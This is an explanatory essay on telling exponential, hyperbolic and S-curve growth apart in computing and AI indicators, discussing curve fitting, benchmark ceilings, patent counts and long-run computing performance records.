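# Is the pace of change in computing and information technology hyperbolic or levelling off? How to tell from the evidence

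## Three kinds of growth and what each predicts

Engineers and economists track technical change with indicators, which are quantities measured over time, such as calculations per second, transistors per chip, patents per year and scores on tests for AI systems. Many indicators have risen steeply for decades, but forecasters disagree about what kind of curve they follow. The usual assumption is exponential growth, in which an indicator rises by a constant percentage every year. Some forecasters think growth is hyperbolic, which means that the percentage rate itself increases and the formula goes to infinity at a fixed date. Others expect every indicator to follow an S-curve, which rises faster and faster at first and then flattens.

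The hyperbolic view has a long history. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that gives "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity". *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg) lists nine things that writers have since meant by "singularity", from plain acceleration to the arrival of machines cleverer than people. Few if any of those writers expect progress to become literally infinite. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) takes the opposing view, stated in one of its headings as "There are Only S-Curves". Modis mainly criticises the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who once drew the opposite conclusion from the same list of historical events.

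The choice of curve matters because curves that agree over the last ten years can differ greatly over the next ten. On an exponential, doublings come at equal intervals, so planners have the same time to prepare for each one. On a hyperbola, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and most of the growth happens near the end. On an S-curve, the expected doublings stop coming. The choice matters more now that AI systems do part of the research that improves AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out what that feedback loop could produce, and the answer depends heavily on which growth law holds.

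### The growth laws

Write x for the indicator, t for time and dx/dt for the speed at which x changes. Exponential growth obeys

dx/dt = kx, with the solution x(t) = x₀ · exp(kt),

where x₀ is the starting value, k is the growth rate and exp is the exponential function. The doubling time, the time x needs to become twice as large, is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k. Since x does not appear in that expression, the hundredth doubling takes exactly as long as the first. At 10% a year, compounded continuously, each one takes 6.9 years.

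Now let the growth rate depend on the size already reached. The simplest way to do this is to raise x to a power above one:

dx/dt = kx^(1+e), with e above zero.

Dividing both sides by x shows that the percentage growth rate is kx^e, which climbs as x climbs. This is hyperbolic growth, and its solution is

x(t) = (x₀^(−e) − ekt)^(−1/e).

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t* = 1/(ekx₀^e). As t approaches this date, called the finite-time singularity, x goes to infinity.

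A quantity can pass every finite level before a fixed date if its doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. With e = 1, a starting value of 1 and an initial growth rate of 10% a year, the formula becomes 1/(1 − 0.1t), and the first doubling takes 5 years. By then x is twice as large, so its growth rate is twice as high, and the next doubling takes 2.5 years, the one after that 1.25. The sum 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … never gets past 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. A smaller positive e makes the doubling times shrink more slowly, but their total is still finite. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, stress that any positive e is enough, however small.

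Nothing measurable becomes infinite, so something the formula leaves out must take over by the date of the singularity, and probably a good while before. Johansen and Sornette describe such singularities as idealisations that foreshadow a change of regime. Sandberg compares them with the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which show the limits of those theories without discrediting them elsewhere. Some growth theorists have been stricter, requiring that knowledge never become infinite in finite time, which rules out powers of x above one, and that it not start from zero at a finite date in the past, which rules out powers below one. Among the power laws, only the exponential meets both conditions. Sandberg replies that a highly simplified model need not hold for ever to fit the present and the near future. That seems right, since an exponential will not hold for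 ever either. A fitted hyperbola should therefore be judged by how well it describes the years before its singularity. When Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a hyperbola for world population in 1960, critics focused on the infinity at its end.

Logistic growth, the standard S-curve, adds a brake to the exponential:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), with the solution x(t) = K / (1 + ((K − x₀)/x₀) · exp(−rt)).

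K is the ceiling. While x is far below K, the bracket in the first equation is close to one and growth is almost exponential at the rate r. As x nears K, the bracket goes to zero and growth stops. Modis describes the rate of growth as proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. The product of the two is largest at K/2, the inflection point, where the curve stops steepening. The doubling time lengthens from the start, and once x reaches K/2 it can no longer double.

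Growth is superexponential if its doubling time keeps shrinking, but Ord shows that such growth need not reach a singularity. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of x, as in dx/dt = kx(1 + ln x), then a quantity that starts at 1 follows the double exponential x(t) = exp(exp(kt) − 1). People easily mistake this curve for a hyperbola because its growth rate grows exponentially, yet x is finite at every date. Kurzweil, despite his association with the singularity, preferred this law because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Ord also gives a milder case, in which an AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continues, the curve is only exp(0.05t²), which has no singularity, although the early growth looks like the approach to one.

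### Quantities that start alike

Several quantities start at 1 and initially grow by 10% a year. One is exponential, one is the hyperbola 1/(1 − 0.1t), and one is logistic with a ceiling of 10. The logistic needs r = 0.111 because the ceiling already reduces its growth rate by a tenth at the start. A double exponential is included for comparison.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
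|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.32 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 5.06 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |

With e = 1, the hyperbola soon separates from the exponential. It is about a fifth higher at year 5 and four times as high at year 9. With e = 0.1 and the same 10% start, the values are 1.67 at year 5 and 2.57 at year 9, within 5% of the exponential, and the singularity moves from year 10 to year 100. So a hyperbola with a small e can be hard to tell from an exponential, and its singularity can be very hard to date. Johansen and Sornette had this difficulty with world population, where assumed singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the recent acceleration, with fits of varying quality.

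The logistic is even harder to recognise. On ordinary graph paper it keeps steepening until its inflection point, just before year 20. By then its percentage growth rate has fallen from 10% to under 6%, but the yearly gains have kept rising, so a reader who looks only at the gains sees acceleration. Its first three doublings take 7.3, 8.8 and 16.1 years, and it levels off before a fourth.

### Why an early ceiling is mostly a guess

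After nine years the logistic has reached 23% of its ceiling, but a forecaster with only those nine years of data would have little reason to suspect a ceiling. Although the exponential in the table is 6% above the logistic by year 9, one that grows at 9.45% a year stays within about 1.2% of it for the whole nine years, and few data series about technology are that accurate.

An S-curve can be hard to tell from an exponential even after it has passed about 13% of its ceiling, the point at which Modis concludes that the two can no longer be confused. He is right about the two curves he compares, the S-curve and the exponential that it follows in its distant past, because the exponential is by then 15% higher. But a forecaster has only the exponential that best fits the data so far, and refitting it as data arrive removes most of that gap. In Modis's own example, cumulative oil production in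 the United States, an exponential fits the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic does, although production had by then reached around 20% of the logistic's ceiling.

Estimating where the ceiling lies is harder than noticing that there is one. In the logistic equation, the ceiling K appears only in the term that slows growth, and that term has little effect early on. If the ceiling in the example is raised from 10 to 100 and initial growth stays at 10%, the value at year 9 rises only from 2.32 to 2.45, a difference of about 5%.

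In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling stayed under 20%, with 90% confidence. (Modis has elsewhere given 95% confidence for much the same rule.) Modis reports an uncertainty of up to 75% either way for a fit to world population, which he put at only 23% of its ceiling. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) cites the stricter view that no ceiling estimated before the midpoint is trustworthy. The Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016 give this view some support. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, their projected final size stabilized only when the data ran slightly past the turning point.

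Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) warns from long experience that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as their settings allow, and that noisy data make this worse. His remedy is to run several fits and keep the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. A fitted ceiling just above the latest data point is therefore weak evidence that growth is about to stop.

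None of this counts against S-curves as such. Ord expects a ceiling of some kind, and Kurzweil grants that his exponentials will eventually bend. They disagree with Modis about how far away the ceiling is. Modis argues that it must be fairly near, because a process that has completed less than a tenth of its growth cannot yet have a serious impact on society. Once the impact is serious, then, the process can grow only by a further factor of about ten, or fourteen at most in his examples. It is hard to see why this should be true of technology. Computers were already handling bank accounts and airline bookings in 1982. Yet by Modis's own account, the number of transistors in a microprocessor doubled every two years from the early 1970s, so the chips of 1982 had roughly a thirty-thousandth as many transistors as those of 2012.

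### Two plots

Plotting the indicator over time on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, helps to tell the curves apart. An exponential becomes a straight line, superexponential growth curves upwards and an S-curve bends towards the horizontal. Johansen and Sornette plotted world population this way from the year 0 and found a strong upward curve until about 1970. The logarithmic scale also removes the "knee" where an exponential seems to take off suddenly on an ordinary scale. The knee is an illusion, because its position depends on how far the vertical axis is stretched.

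The second plot shows the percentage growth rate against the size of the indicator, with no time axis. For an exponential, the points lie on a flat line because the rate is always k. For a hyperbola, they rise, in a straight line if e = 1. For a logistic, they fall in a straight line that reaches zero at the ceiling. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska (2025), in *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, point out that when the points lie on a falling straight line, ordinary linear regression gives both r and K, with error estimates, with no need to fit the S-curve itself.

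Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, plotted the percentage growth rate of world population against population size. The rate rises with population over some 12,000 years, then falls from the mid-1960s. They use the case to explain a famous series of failed forecasts. In the early twentieth century, the biologist Raymond Pearl assumed that human numbers follow a logistic curve and predicted one ceiling after another, and the population exceeded each of them. The same plot would have shown that the growth rate was still rising in Pearl's day.

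The second plot is clearer but noisier, because each growth rate comes from the difference between two measurements. If every yearly figure in the worked example has an independent error of 1%, each growth rate is uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points. That is nearly as much as the logistic's growth rate falls over the first nine years, from 10% to 8.5%.

A rising line also needs care, because both a hyperbola and a double exponential produce one, though the double exponential's line gradually flattens. Lehman and colleagues treat a rising line as the sign of runaway growth with a singularity, which holds for the straight line they fitted. In the worked example, when the indicator has doubled, the hyperbola is growing at 20% a year and the double exponential at 17%. When it has grown tenfold, the rates are 100% and 33%. Even a long series cannot quite settle whether a singularity exists,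 because, as Ord shows, that depends on how the growth rate behaves at every size up to infinity, and any data set stops well short of that.

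## Choosing what to measure: why some indicators flatten while others accelerate

Both plots need an indicator, and the choice of indicator often determines the answer. Between 1986 and 2007 nobody broke the official speed record for jet aircraft, while the world's computing capacity grew by 58% a year. Both are fair measures of a technology, but a forecaster would conclude that progress levels off if they generalised from aircraft, and the opposite if they generalised from computers. Much of the difference between such cases comes from what the indicator counts, so a reader can often guess the shape of the curve before seeing any data.

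### Scores and lists with a top

A bounded indicator has a highest possible value by definition. For example, the percentage of exam questions that an AI model answers correctly cannot exceed 100%. An unbounded indicator, such as calculations per second, has no such maximum, although physical limits or cost may eventually stop its growth. A bounded indicator that keeps rising must eventually flatten, even if the ability it measures keeps improving.

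MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that AI developers long used to compare language models, is a typical case. Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), an essay that fits curves to five measures of AI progress, gives scores of 88.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1, both models from 2024. The share of wrong answers fell by 30%, from 11.7% to 8.2%, but the score rose by only 4%, which looks like stagnation. A later model could gain at most 8.2 points on the same exam, however much better it was.

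One fix is to replace the score with the odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. Odds have no upper limit in principle, and here they rose by almost half, from 7.5 to 11.2. But if 5% of the answers in the exam's key are wrong, a perfect model will score 95% and its odds will stop at 19. The mix of questions also affects the shape of the curve. If most questions are about equally hard, a model whose ability improves steadily will still produce an S-curve, with scores that stay low for a long time, then climb quickly and then level off.

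A count from a fixed list has the same defect, which affects one of the most striking figures of 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results in the six months to early December 2026, 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems were resolved. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the most in any earlier year was four.

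A pace of 64 problems a year is sixteen times the previous best of four, but it cannot last. At most 68 problems on the list are still open, so at this pace they will run out in little more than a year. If AI systems and mathematicians instead solve 32% of the remaining problems every half-year, the half-yearly count will fall from 32 to 22, 15 and then 10, even though their ability hasn't changed. The problems that stay open longest are probably also the hardest. A lower count in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that AI had stopped getting better at mathematics. The jump is better evidence of a change in pace, because the shortage of open problems that lowers later counts can hardly have caused it.

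How large a success looks also depends on how many problems it is measured against. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI results on 372 open problems. It classed 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, which makes the success rate 9%. Ninety of the results concern problems on a list of the 500 most important, or 18% of that list. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems, and 372 is less than 1% of that number.

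Some lists also change as people solve the problems on them. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. Each new edition moves solved problems to an archive and replaces them with others. The edition of 6 October has no category for solved problems. It marks 243 of its 500 entries as open with special cases solved, and most of the rest as open. The solved share of the current edition will therefore stay near zero however fast mathematics advances, while a running total over all editions has no upper limit. The research group Epoch AI also edits its *open problems*, a benchmark of unsolved questions, which it expanded to 50 problems in July 2026 while removing two. It credits AI with a solution only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI, and it withheld credit in one case because the human authors could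 not clearly separate their reasoning from the machine's.

Even with a stable list, a count gives every item the same weight. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* looks at the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a popular test for language models because there are so many. Most are isolated questions whose answers have no wider implications. Google's Gemini found the solution to one in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. A raw count gives that find the same weight as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics until Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's Claude models in November 2026.

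### Devices and the functions they serve

The air speed record flattened for a different reason. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on mistaken S-curve forecasts, describes how three or four kinds of engine held the record in turn, from propellers to ramjets. Engineers improved each kind until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last kind reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record has stood since 1976, which the essay attributes to a lack of economic and political will to develop anything faster.

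People have flown faster than any jet. By 1967 the American X-15, a rocket plane launched from under a bomber's wing, had already passed 7,000 km/h, and astronauts in orbit travel at about 28,000 km/h. Neither counts towards the record for jet aircraft, so the ceiling applies to a class of device. A forecaster has to decide whether the question is about that class or about the function it serves. For an airline the class matters, because it can't use rockets.

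Modis's claim that there are only S-curves could be true of every device without settling how the function the devices perform will grow. Suppose each new device has a ceiling ten times as high as the last. If successors arrive every 20 years, the function improves tenfold every 20 years, or about 12% a year, which is exponential growth with some ripples. If each successor takes half as long to arrive as the one before, the function follows a hyperbola. If no successor comes, the function flattens with the last device. The forecast depends on how often successors arrive and how much better they are, and the current device's S-curve gives no information about either.

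Forecasters have tried to get around this by fitting the whole sequence of curves. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) models AI development as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of research. Its main indicator is the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The fitted waves have midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024, and ceilings of about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. Jin and colleagues conclude that AI development was fastest around 2024 and that the current wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation appears. They consider a technological singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future.

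The ceiling of 1,665 has weak support. The data end in 2023, when the wave had reached only 42% of that ceiling, and Debecker and Modis required at least half for an error under 20%. The estimate of where growth will stop also depends on how the systems are grouped. Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between the two. For 2023 these curves add up to about 770 systems, almost exactly the value of the curve for the total. But their ceilings add up to about 1,255, while the ceiling for the total, with all its waves, is 1,743, almost 40% higher.

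The comparison with other formulas is also closer than the conclusion suggests. The Akaike information criterion penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better. The sum of logistics scored 168.6 and the exponential 443.7, but the log-periodic power law, a formula that normally describes wave-like acceleration towards a critical date, scored 168.9. The difference of 0.3 is negligible, so the record of notable systems fits a model in which growth has just peaked about as well as one designed for growth that is running towards a singularity.

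Later results do not suggest that the field had passed its fastest point. In mid-2025, djbinder recalls, the headline was that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months later. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the length of tasks AI systems can complete also exceeded an S-curve that a Wharton team had fitted early in 2026.

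None of this contradicts the fitted curve. Jin and colleagues counted systems, and the yearly number of notable systems may well have peaked in 2024 while each new one improved on the last by more than before. Their mistake was to infer the pace of AI from that count. Their model allows for new waves after a breakthrough, but the advances of 2025 and 2026 came too early to be the fourth wave they expected. That wave was supposed to emerge as the third neared exhaustion, which on their dates means the 2030s. If a defender of the model can count any unexpected acceleration as the start of another wave, the model no longer rules anything out.

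It is still reasonable to ask whether a successor will come. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that, for air speed, a good engineer could have worked out the limit of the ramjet, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next step. Both would have used knowledge of engines and budgets that isn't in any list of past records.

### Information and material quantities

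The total amount of information has grown faster and for longer than most material quantities. Hilbert and López (2011) made the standard inventory in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. They tracked 60 analogue and digital technologies from 1986 to 2007 and measured storage and communication in optimally compressed bytes, so that inefficient file formats would not count as extra information. In 2007 humanity could store 2.9 × 10²⁰ bytes and carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second on general-purpose computers. The doubling times and multiples in the table follow from their yearly growth rates.

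| Capacity, 1986–2007 | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 1.5 years | about 15,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years | about 180-fold |
| Storage | 23% | 3.3 years | about 77-fold |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 11.9 years | 3.4-fold |

All of these measure information technology over the same years, yet total growth ranges from threefold to fifteen-thousandfold. The rates are averages, so they cannot show whether growth sped up or slowed down within the period. Broadcasting probably grew so slowly because radio and television already reached much of the world's population in 1986.

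Capacity can grow faster than quantities of material because it is a product of several factors. Telecommunication capacity is the number of devices or subscriptions multiplied by the performance of the hardware in each and the degree of compression. The number of subscriptions depends on population, which is levelling off, but hardware performance and compression do not depend on population. Better compression alone allowed the same telecommunication hardware to carry about three times as much information in 2007 as in 1986. Compression has a limit, since a message cannot shrink below the information it contains, and hardware needs energy and materials. But engineers can fit more bits on the same piece of material, while the tonnage of steel can grow only by using more material.

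One forecast shows what can go wrong when someone assumes that information has a material limit. Makarenko (2011), in *Phenomenological Model for Growth of Volumes Digital Data*, used yearly figures for the world's production of digital data, which rose from 186 exabytes in 2006 to 2,502 in 2012 (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes, and a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes). Given the paper's date, at least the last figure must have been a forecast. An exponential and a logistic curve both fitted almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.9997 and 0.9999. Makarenko chose the logistic curve, which put the ceiling at 13.2 zettabytes a year, with half of that reached by mid-2015 and 90% by 2020.

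His main reason was that exponential growth would have humanity producing more bits in 2342 than there are elementary particles in the universe. That is a good argument against exponential growth until 2342, but it has no bearing on growth until 2020. He also extended both curves back to the year when each would give one bit of data, and compared the results with the early history of the telegraph and its successors. By his own measure the exponential did better, missing by about one year while the logistic missed by about seven. Finally, he argued that data production should level off as population does, because people are the main source and main consumers of data. This would follow if the amount of data per person also had a ceiling. In his model that amount peaks in 2023, but only because the logistic curve for total data has already flattened by then.

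The market-research firm IDC, whose earlier figures Makarenko had used, estimated in March 2021 that people and machines had created or copied 64.2 zettabytes of data in 2020. The logistic curve gives 11.8 zettabytes for that year, less than a fifth as much, while the exponential curve that Makarenko rejected gives 63.7. The exponential's close match is partly luck, because IDC changed its methods over the years, but those changes are unlikely to explain the fivefold gap between the logistic curve and IDC's estimate.

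Makarenko's data did show yearly growth slowing, from 72% in 2007 to 47% in 2012. A logistic curve extends such a fall until growth reaches zero, but growth instead averaged about 50% a year from 2012 to 2020. IDC then expected it to slow to 23% a year until 2025, which would still have brought the total to about 180 zettabytes that year. A growth rate can fall for years, stop falling and fall again with no sign of a ceiling. The total also depends heavily on what counts as data. IDC estimated that less than 2% of the data created in 2020 was still in storage the following year, so a series for data kept would have been far lower than the series for data created and might have grown at a different rate.

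### Activity and results

Patents and papers are popular indicators because offices and libraries have counted them for a long time. They measure what inventors and researchers do, not how much anyone else benefits. United States patents are especially instructive because two teams found different growth laws in nearly the same record.

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, used the cumulative number of patents, N, from 1835 to 2010. They assumed hyperbolic growth, with an exponent z in place of the earlier e, then tried successive years for the singularity and kept the one that fitted best. For the data after 1980, the best fit put the singularity in 2027, with z about 1.14. With that exponent, each doubling of the total multiplies the number of new patents per year by 4.4, whereas exponential growth would only double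 it.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) uses patents from 1800 to 2020 and fits an exponential, which has no singularity, from 1900 onwards. The disagreement with Solé and colleagues comes mainly from the choice of years, as their own data show. Their plot of new patents per year against the total has several stretches with different slopes. During the industrial revolution, new patents rose in proportion to the total, which is exponential growth. In the long stretch after it, which includes two world wars and the Depression, they rose only with the square root of the total, so the percentage growth rate fell. In the most recent stretch, they rose roughly with the square of the total. An exponential fitted from 1900 averages the slow and fast decades, whereas a hyperbola fitted from 1980 covers only the fast ones.

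Solé and colleagues started in 1980 because new management policies at the patent office had caused a drop in the series before then. But procedural changes can also make a series rise, and they admit in a footnote that the choice of segment is "far from simple". They also expect their hyperbola to be temporary if inventors stop building on old patents.

Later patents provide a direct test of the fitted hyperbola. The US office numbers its ordinary patents in sequence, and the numbers rose from about 7.9 million at the end of 2010 to 10 million in June 2018. That is an increase of 27%, whereas the hyperbola implies roughly 70%. Patenting did grow faster than its twentieth-century average, but far too slowly to follow the curve towards a singularity in 2027.

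Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies it uses. In the same record, the number of distinct codes grew even more slowly, increasing only linearly until 1980. Bellina and colleagues treat patents as combinations of codes. In their fit, the number of patents doubles with about every 16,600 new codes, so a steady supply of new codes yields exponential growth in patents. By 2020 there were 160,586 codes, and the formula gives about 821 new patents for each new code at that level, compared with about 29 at half that number of codes.

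The records of a single patent office can show hyperbolic, exponential or linear growth, depending on what is counted. The number of patents is the right indicator of how much inventors file. The number of classification codes comes closer to measuring how often something basically new appears, although officials decide when a new kind of device deserves its own code. The growing number of patents per code may be an early sign of falling research productivity, but it might also mean that firms now file more patents on the same idea. Neither series measures how useful the inventions are.

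In an essay that is half a joke but careful about its method, Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each of five indicators: MMLU scores, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys from a language model, the time between major model releases, the share of code that the assistant Copilot writes, and the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour. For most of them, the fit kept improving as the singularity moved further into the future, so the "best" date was the last one that the search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant singularity is nearly a straight line. Only the count of "emergent" papers had a best fit at a finite date, in 2034.

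The other indicators contributed little to the fitted date. In February 2026, after a reader pointed out errors in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and reran the fit, and the date did not change by even a millisecond. Without the "emergent" papers, the date jumped to the edge of the search range.

Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The claim about excitement is plausible, though counting papers that contain one fashionable word is a crude way to measure it. The claim about machines does not follow, because the chosen indicators were unlikely to curve upward. MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code are percentages, so neither can go to infinity, and the Copilot series has only two points. Pedersen fitted the logarithm of tokens per dollar, so if the logged series is straight, tokens per dollar have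 been growing exponentially.

Jin and colleagues also counted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, from 2008 to 2023, but they included all fields of AI. They found an S-curve with its midpoint in late 2024 and a ceiling of about 389,000 papers. The fitted curve had reached 35% of that ceiling when the data ended. The "emergent" papers come from the same server. The count of all AI papers therefore suggests that AI research is past its fastest growth, while the curve for "emergent" papers has a singularity in 2034. A topic can grow faster than the field around it for a while, but not forever, because it would eventually have more papers than the whole field.

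### A checklist for an indicator

- **Look for a maximum in the definition.** If there is one, work out how close the latest value is and how many more doublings the indicator has room for. With room for less than one, it cannot show further exponential growth.
- **Find out who maintains the list or the test.** Additions, removals and changed rules can bend the curve, so compare only results from the same version.
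- **Ask whether the indicator follows a device or a function.** For a device, find out what might replace it and who would pay for the replacement.
- **Check whether the series is cumulative.** A running total can never fall, and it may go on rising smoothly for years after the yearly additions have peaked.
- **Undo any transformation.** If the forecaster took logarithms before fitting, a straight line stands for exponential growth.
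- **Imagine the indicator doubling with no gain to anyone.** If that is easy to picture, as it is with patents, papers and stored copies, treat the indicator as a measure of activity and look for a measure of results beside it.
- **Try a neighbouring indicator and a different starting year.** A growth law that disappears when papers on one topic give way to papers on the whole field, or when 1980 gives way to 1900, is not yet a finding about technology.

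## Fitting and comparing curves: computing performance since the nineteenth century

For patents, the growth law depended on the starting year. Computing is better suited to careful curve fitting because its records are longer and a calculation per second means much the same thing in 1900 and 2000. Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published a large collection of such records in 2006 and concluded that progress was roughly exponential. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011) and concluded that the growth rate itself had been rising. Their procedure works for almost any indicator.

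### Building a record series

Koh and Magee measured how well technology stores, transports and calculates with information. They measured storage in bits per unit of volume, transport in kilobits per second over a cable, and calculation in millions of instructions per second. Each measure also has a cost version, such as instructions per second per dollar, for a total of six series. Five of them go back to the nineteenth century. Because each series tracks a function rather than a device, the calculation series could continue past the limits of vacuum tubes, running from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

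Nagy and colleagues fitted curves only to the records, meaning the data points that beat every earlier one. If the best machines tested in five successive years score 10, 8, 15, 12 and 40, the records are 10, 15 and 40. With this method, researchers don't have to track every product on the market, which nobody could do for 1910.

A record series can hide a slowdown, though, because it can never fall and a standstill appears in it only as a gap. If the fastest machine of 2000 had still been the fastest in 2010, the series would have stopped in 2000, and a curve fitted to it would have shown no slowdown. The air speed record, for example, has had no new data point since 1976. It helps to record when someone last looked for a new record as well as when the last one was set.

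### One family of curves

Nagy and colleagues fitted a family of curves that contains both the exponential and the hyperbola:

y = (1 + L(a + bt))^(1/L)

Here y is performance, t is time, a sets the level, b sets the speed and L sets the shape. As L approaches zero, the formula approaches the exponential exp(a + bt). If L is negative, the curve is a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity, and −L is the exponent e from the growth law dx/dt = kx^(1+e). If L is positive, growth is slower than exponential. To test for exponential growth, one estimates L and checks whether zero lies within the margin of error. This family of curves includes no S-curve with a ceiling, so the test cannot detect one.

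The growth rate at time t is b/(1 + L(a + bt)). Dividing ln 2 by that rate gives the current doubling time:

doubling time = 0.693 · (1 + L(a + bt))/b

Only the term containing t varies, so the doubling time changes by a constant 0.693L years each year. When L is negative, the doubling time falls, and the singularity is the date when it reaches zero.

Suppose an indicator now doubles every 4 years and L is −0.1. The doubling time shrinks by 0.0693 years every year, so it reaches zero after 4/0.0693, or about 58 years. After 20 years the indicator has grown about 70-fold, compared with 32-fold on an exponential with a constant 4-year doubling time. After 40 years it has grown about 135,000-fold, compared with 1,024-fold on the exponential.

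The date of the singularity is very sensitive to L. With L = −0.05 it is 115 years away, and with L = −0.2 it is 29 years away. An estimate of L can therefore be precise enough to rule out an exponential but still leave the date uncertain by more than 80 years.

In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues derive the family from a model of invention in which an innovation arrives when the last of its requirements is met. If the requirements are numerous and sufficiently independent, statistical theory gives the possible distributions of the arrival date, and a further assumption about costs turns these into the formula above. The model allows L to be negative, zero or positive, so it gives no reason to expect acceleration, and the sign of L has to be estimated from the data.

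### Errors that persist from year to year

The usual way to fit a trend is to take logarithms and draw the straight line that minimises the squared errors, as Koh and Magee did. This method assumes that the trend is straight and that each error is independent of the others. Nagy and colleagues examined the leftover errors and found that both assumptions failed.

Neighbouring errors would tend to be alike because a machine far ahead of the trend raises the record for everyone, and its successors build on the same design. A war or a recession can also hold back a whole industry for several years. Nagy and colleagues allowed for this by letting the correlation between two errors fade exponentially with the time between them.

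Ignoring the correlation between errors when fitting a curve means counting the same evidence several times. Suppose the correlation fades with a characteristic time of three years. Errors one year apart then have a correlation of 0.72, and 100 yearly observations determine the growth rate only about as well as 17 independent ones would. A standard error that assumes independence is therefore about 2.5 times too small, and a few consecutive years above the trend can look like a statistically significant acceleration.

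### The result and its limits

Even with this allowance, Nagy and colleagues estimated L below zero in all six series, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. This is strong evidence against a single exponential over the whole period. However, the estimated dates of the singularities had such large errors that the researchers called them useless for meaningful timing.

They then fitted two other accelerating curves: a piecewise exponential with a single break, whose date the program set, and Kurzweil's double exponential. All the curves were close together over the range of the data but diverged widely when extended a few decades.

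A curve with more parameters nearly always fits better, so Nagy and colleagues compared the curves with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = ln(n) · (number of parameters) − 2 · ln(likelihood)

Here n is the number of data points, and the likelihood is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. Lower scores are better. The exponential has four parameters, including two that describe the errors. The hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the piecewise exponential has six. With 40 data points, each parameter adds 3.7 to the score. The hyperbola therefore scores better than the exponential only if the data are more than 6.3 times as probable under it, and the piecewise exponential only if they are more than 40 times as probable.

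The piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola in every series except bandwidth without cost. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four series out of six. Nagy and colleagues considered the differences much too small to rank the three curves. So the data show that growth accelerated between the nineteenth century and about 2000, but not whether it did so smoothly or in a jump or, if smoothly, whether the curve has a singularity.

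An abstract from the same year, *The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011), puts more weight on the hyperbola. It says finite-time singularities are "possible, plausible, and should be taken seriously". Like Johansen and Sornette, Nagy and his colleagues use the term singularity for a change of regime, and they complain, fairly, that Kurzweil and others dismissed the idea because they took the infinity literally. The abstract also mentions that the hyperbola fits better than the double exponential more often than not, but this is the same four-to-two margin that the full paper calls inconclusive.

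### A smooth acceleration or a break

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 devices by how fast they perform standard tasks, relative to a person working by hand. From 1850 to 2006, computing power rose by a factor of about two trillion, and the price of a given amount of it fell by a factor of seven trillion.

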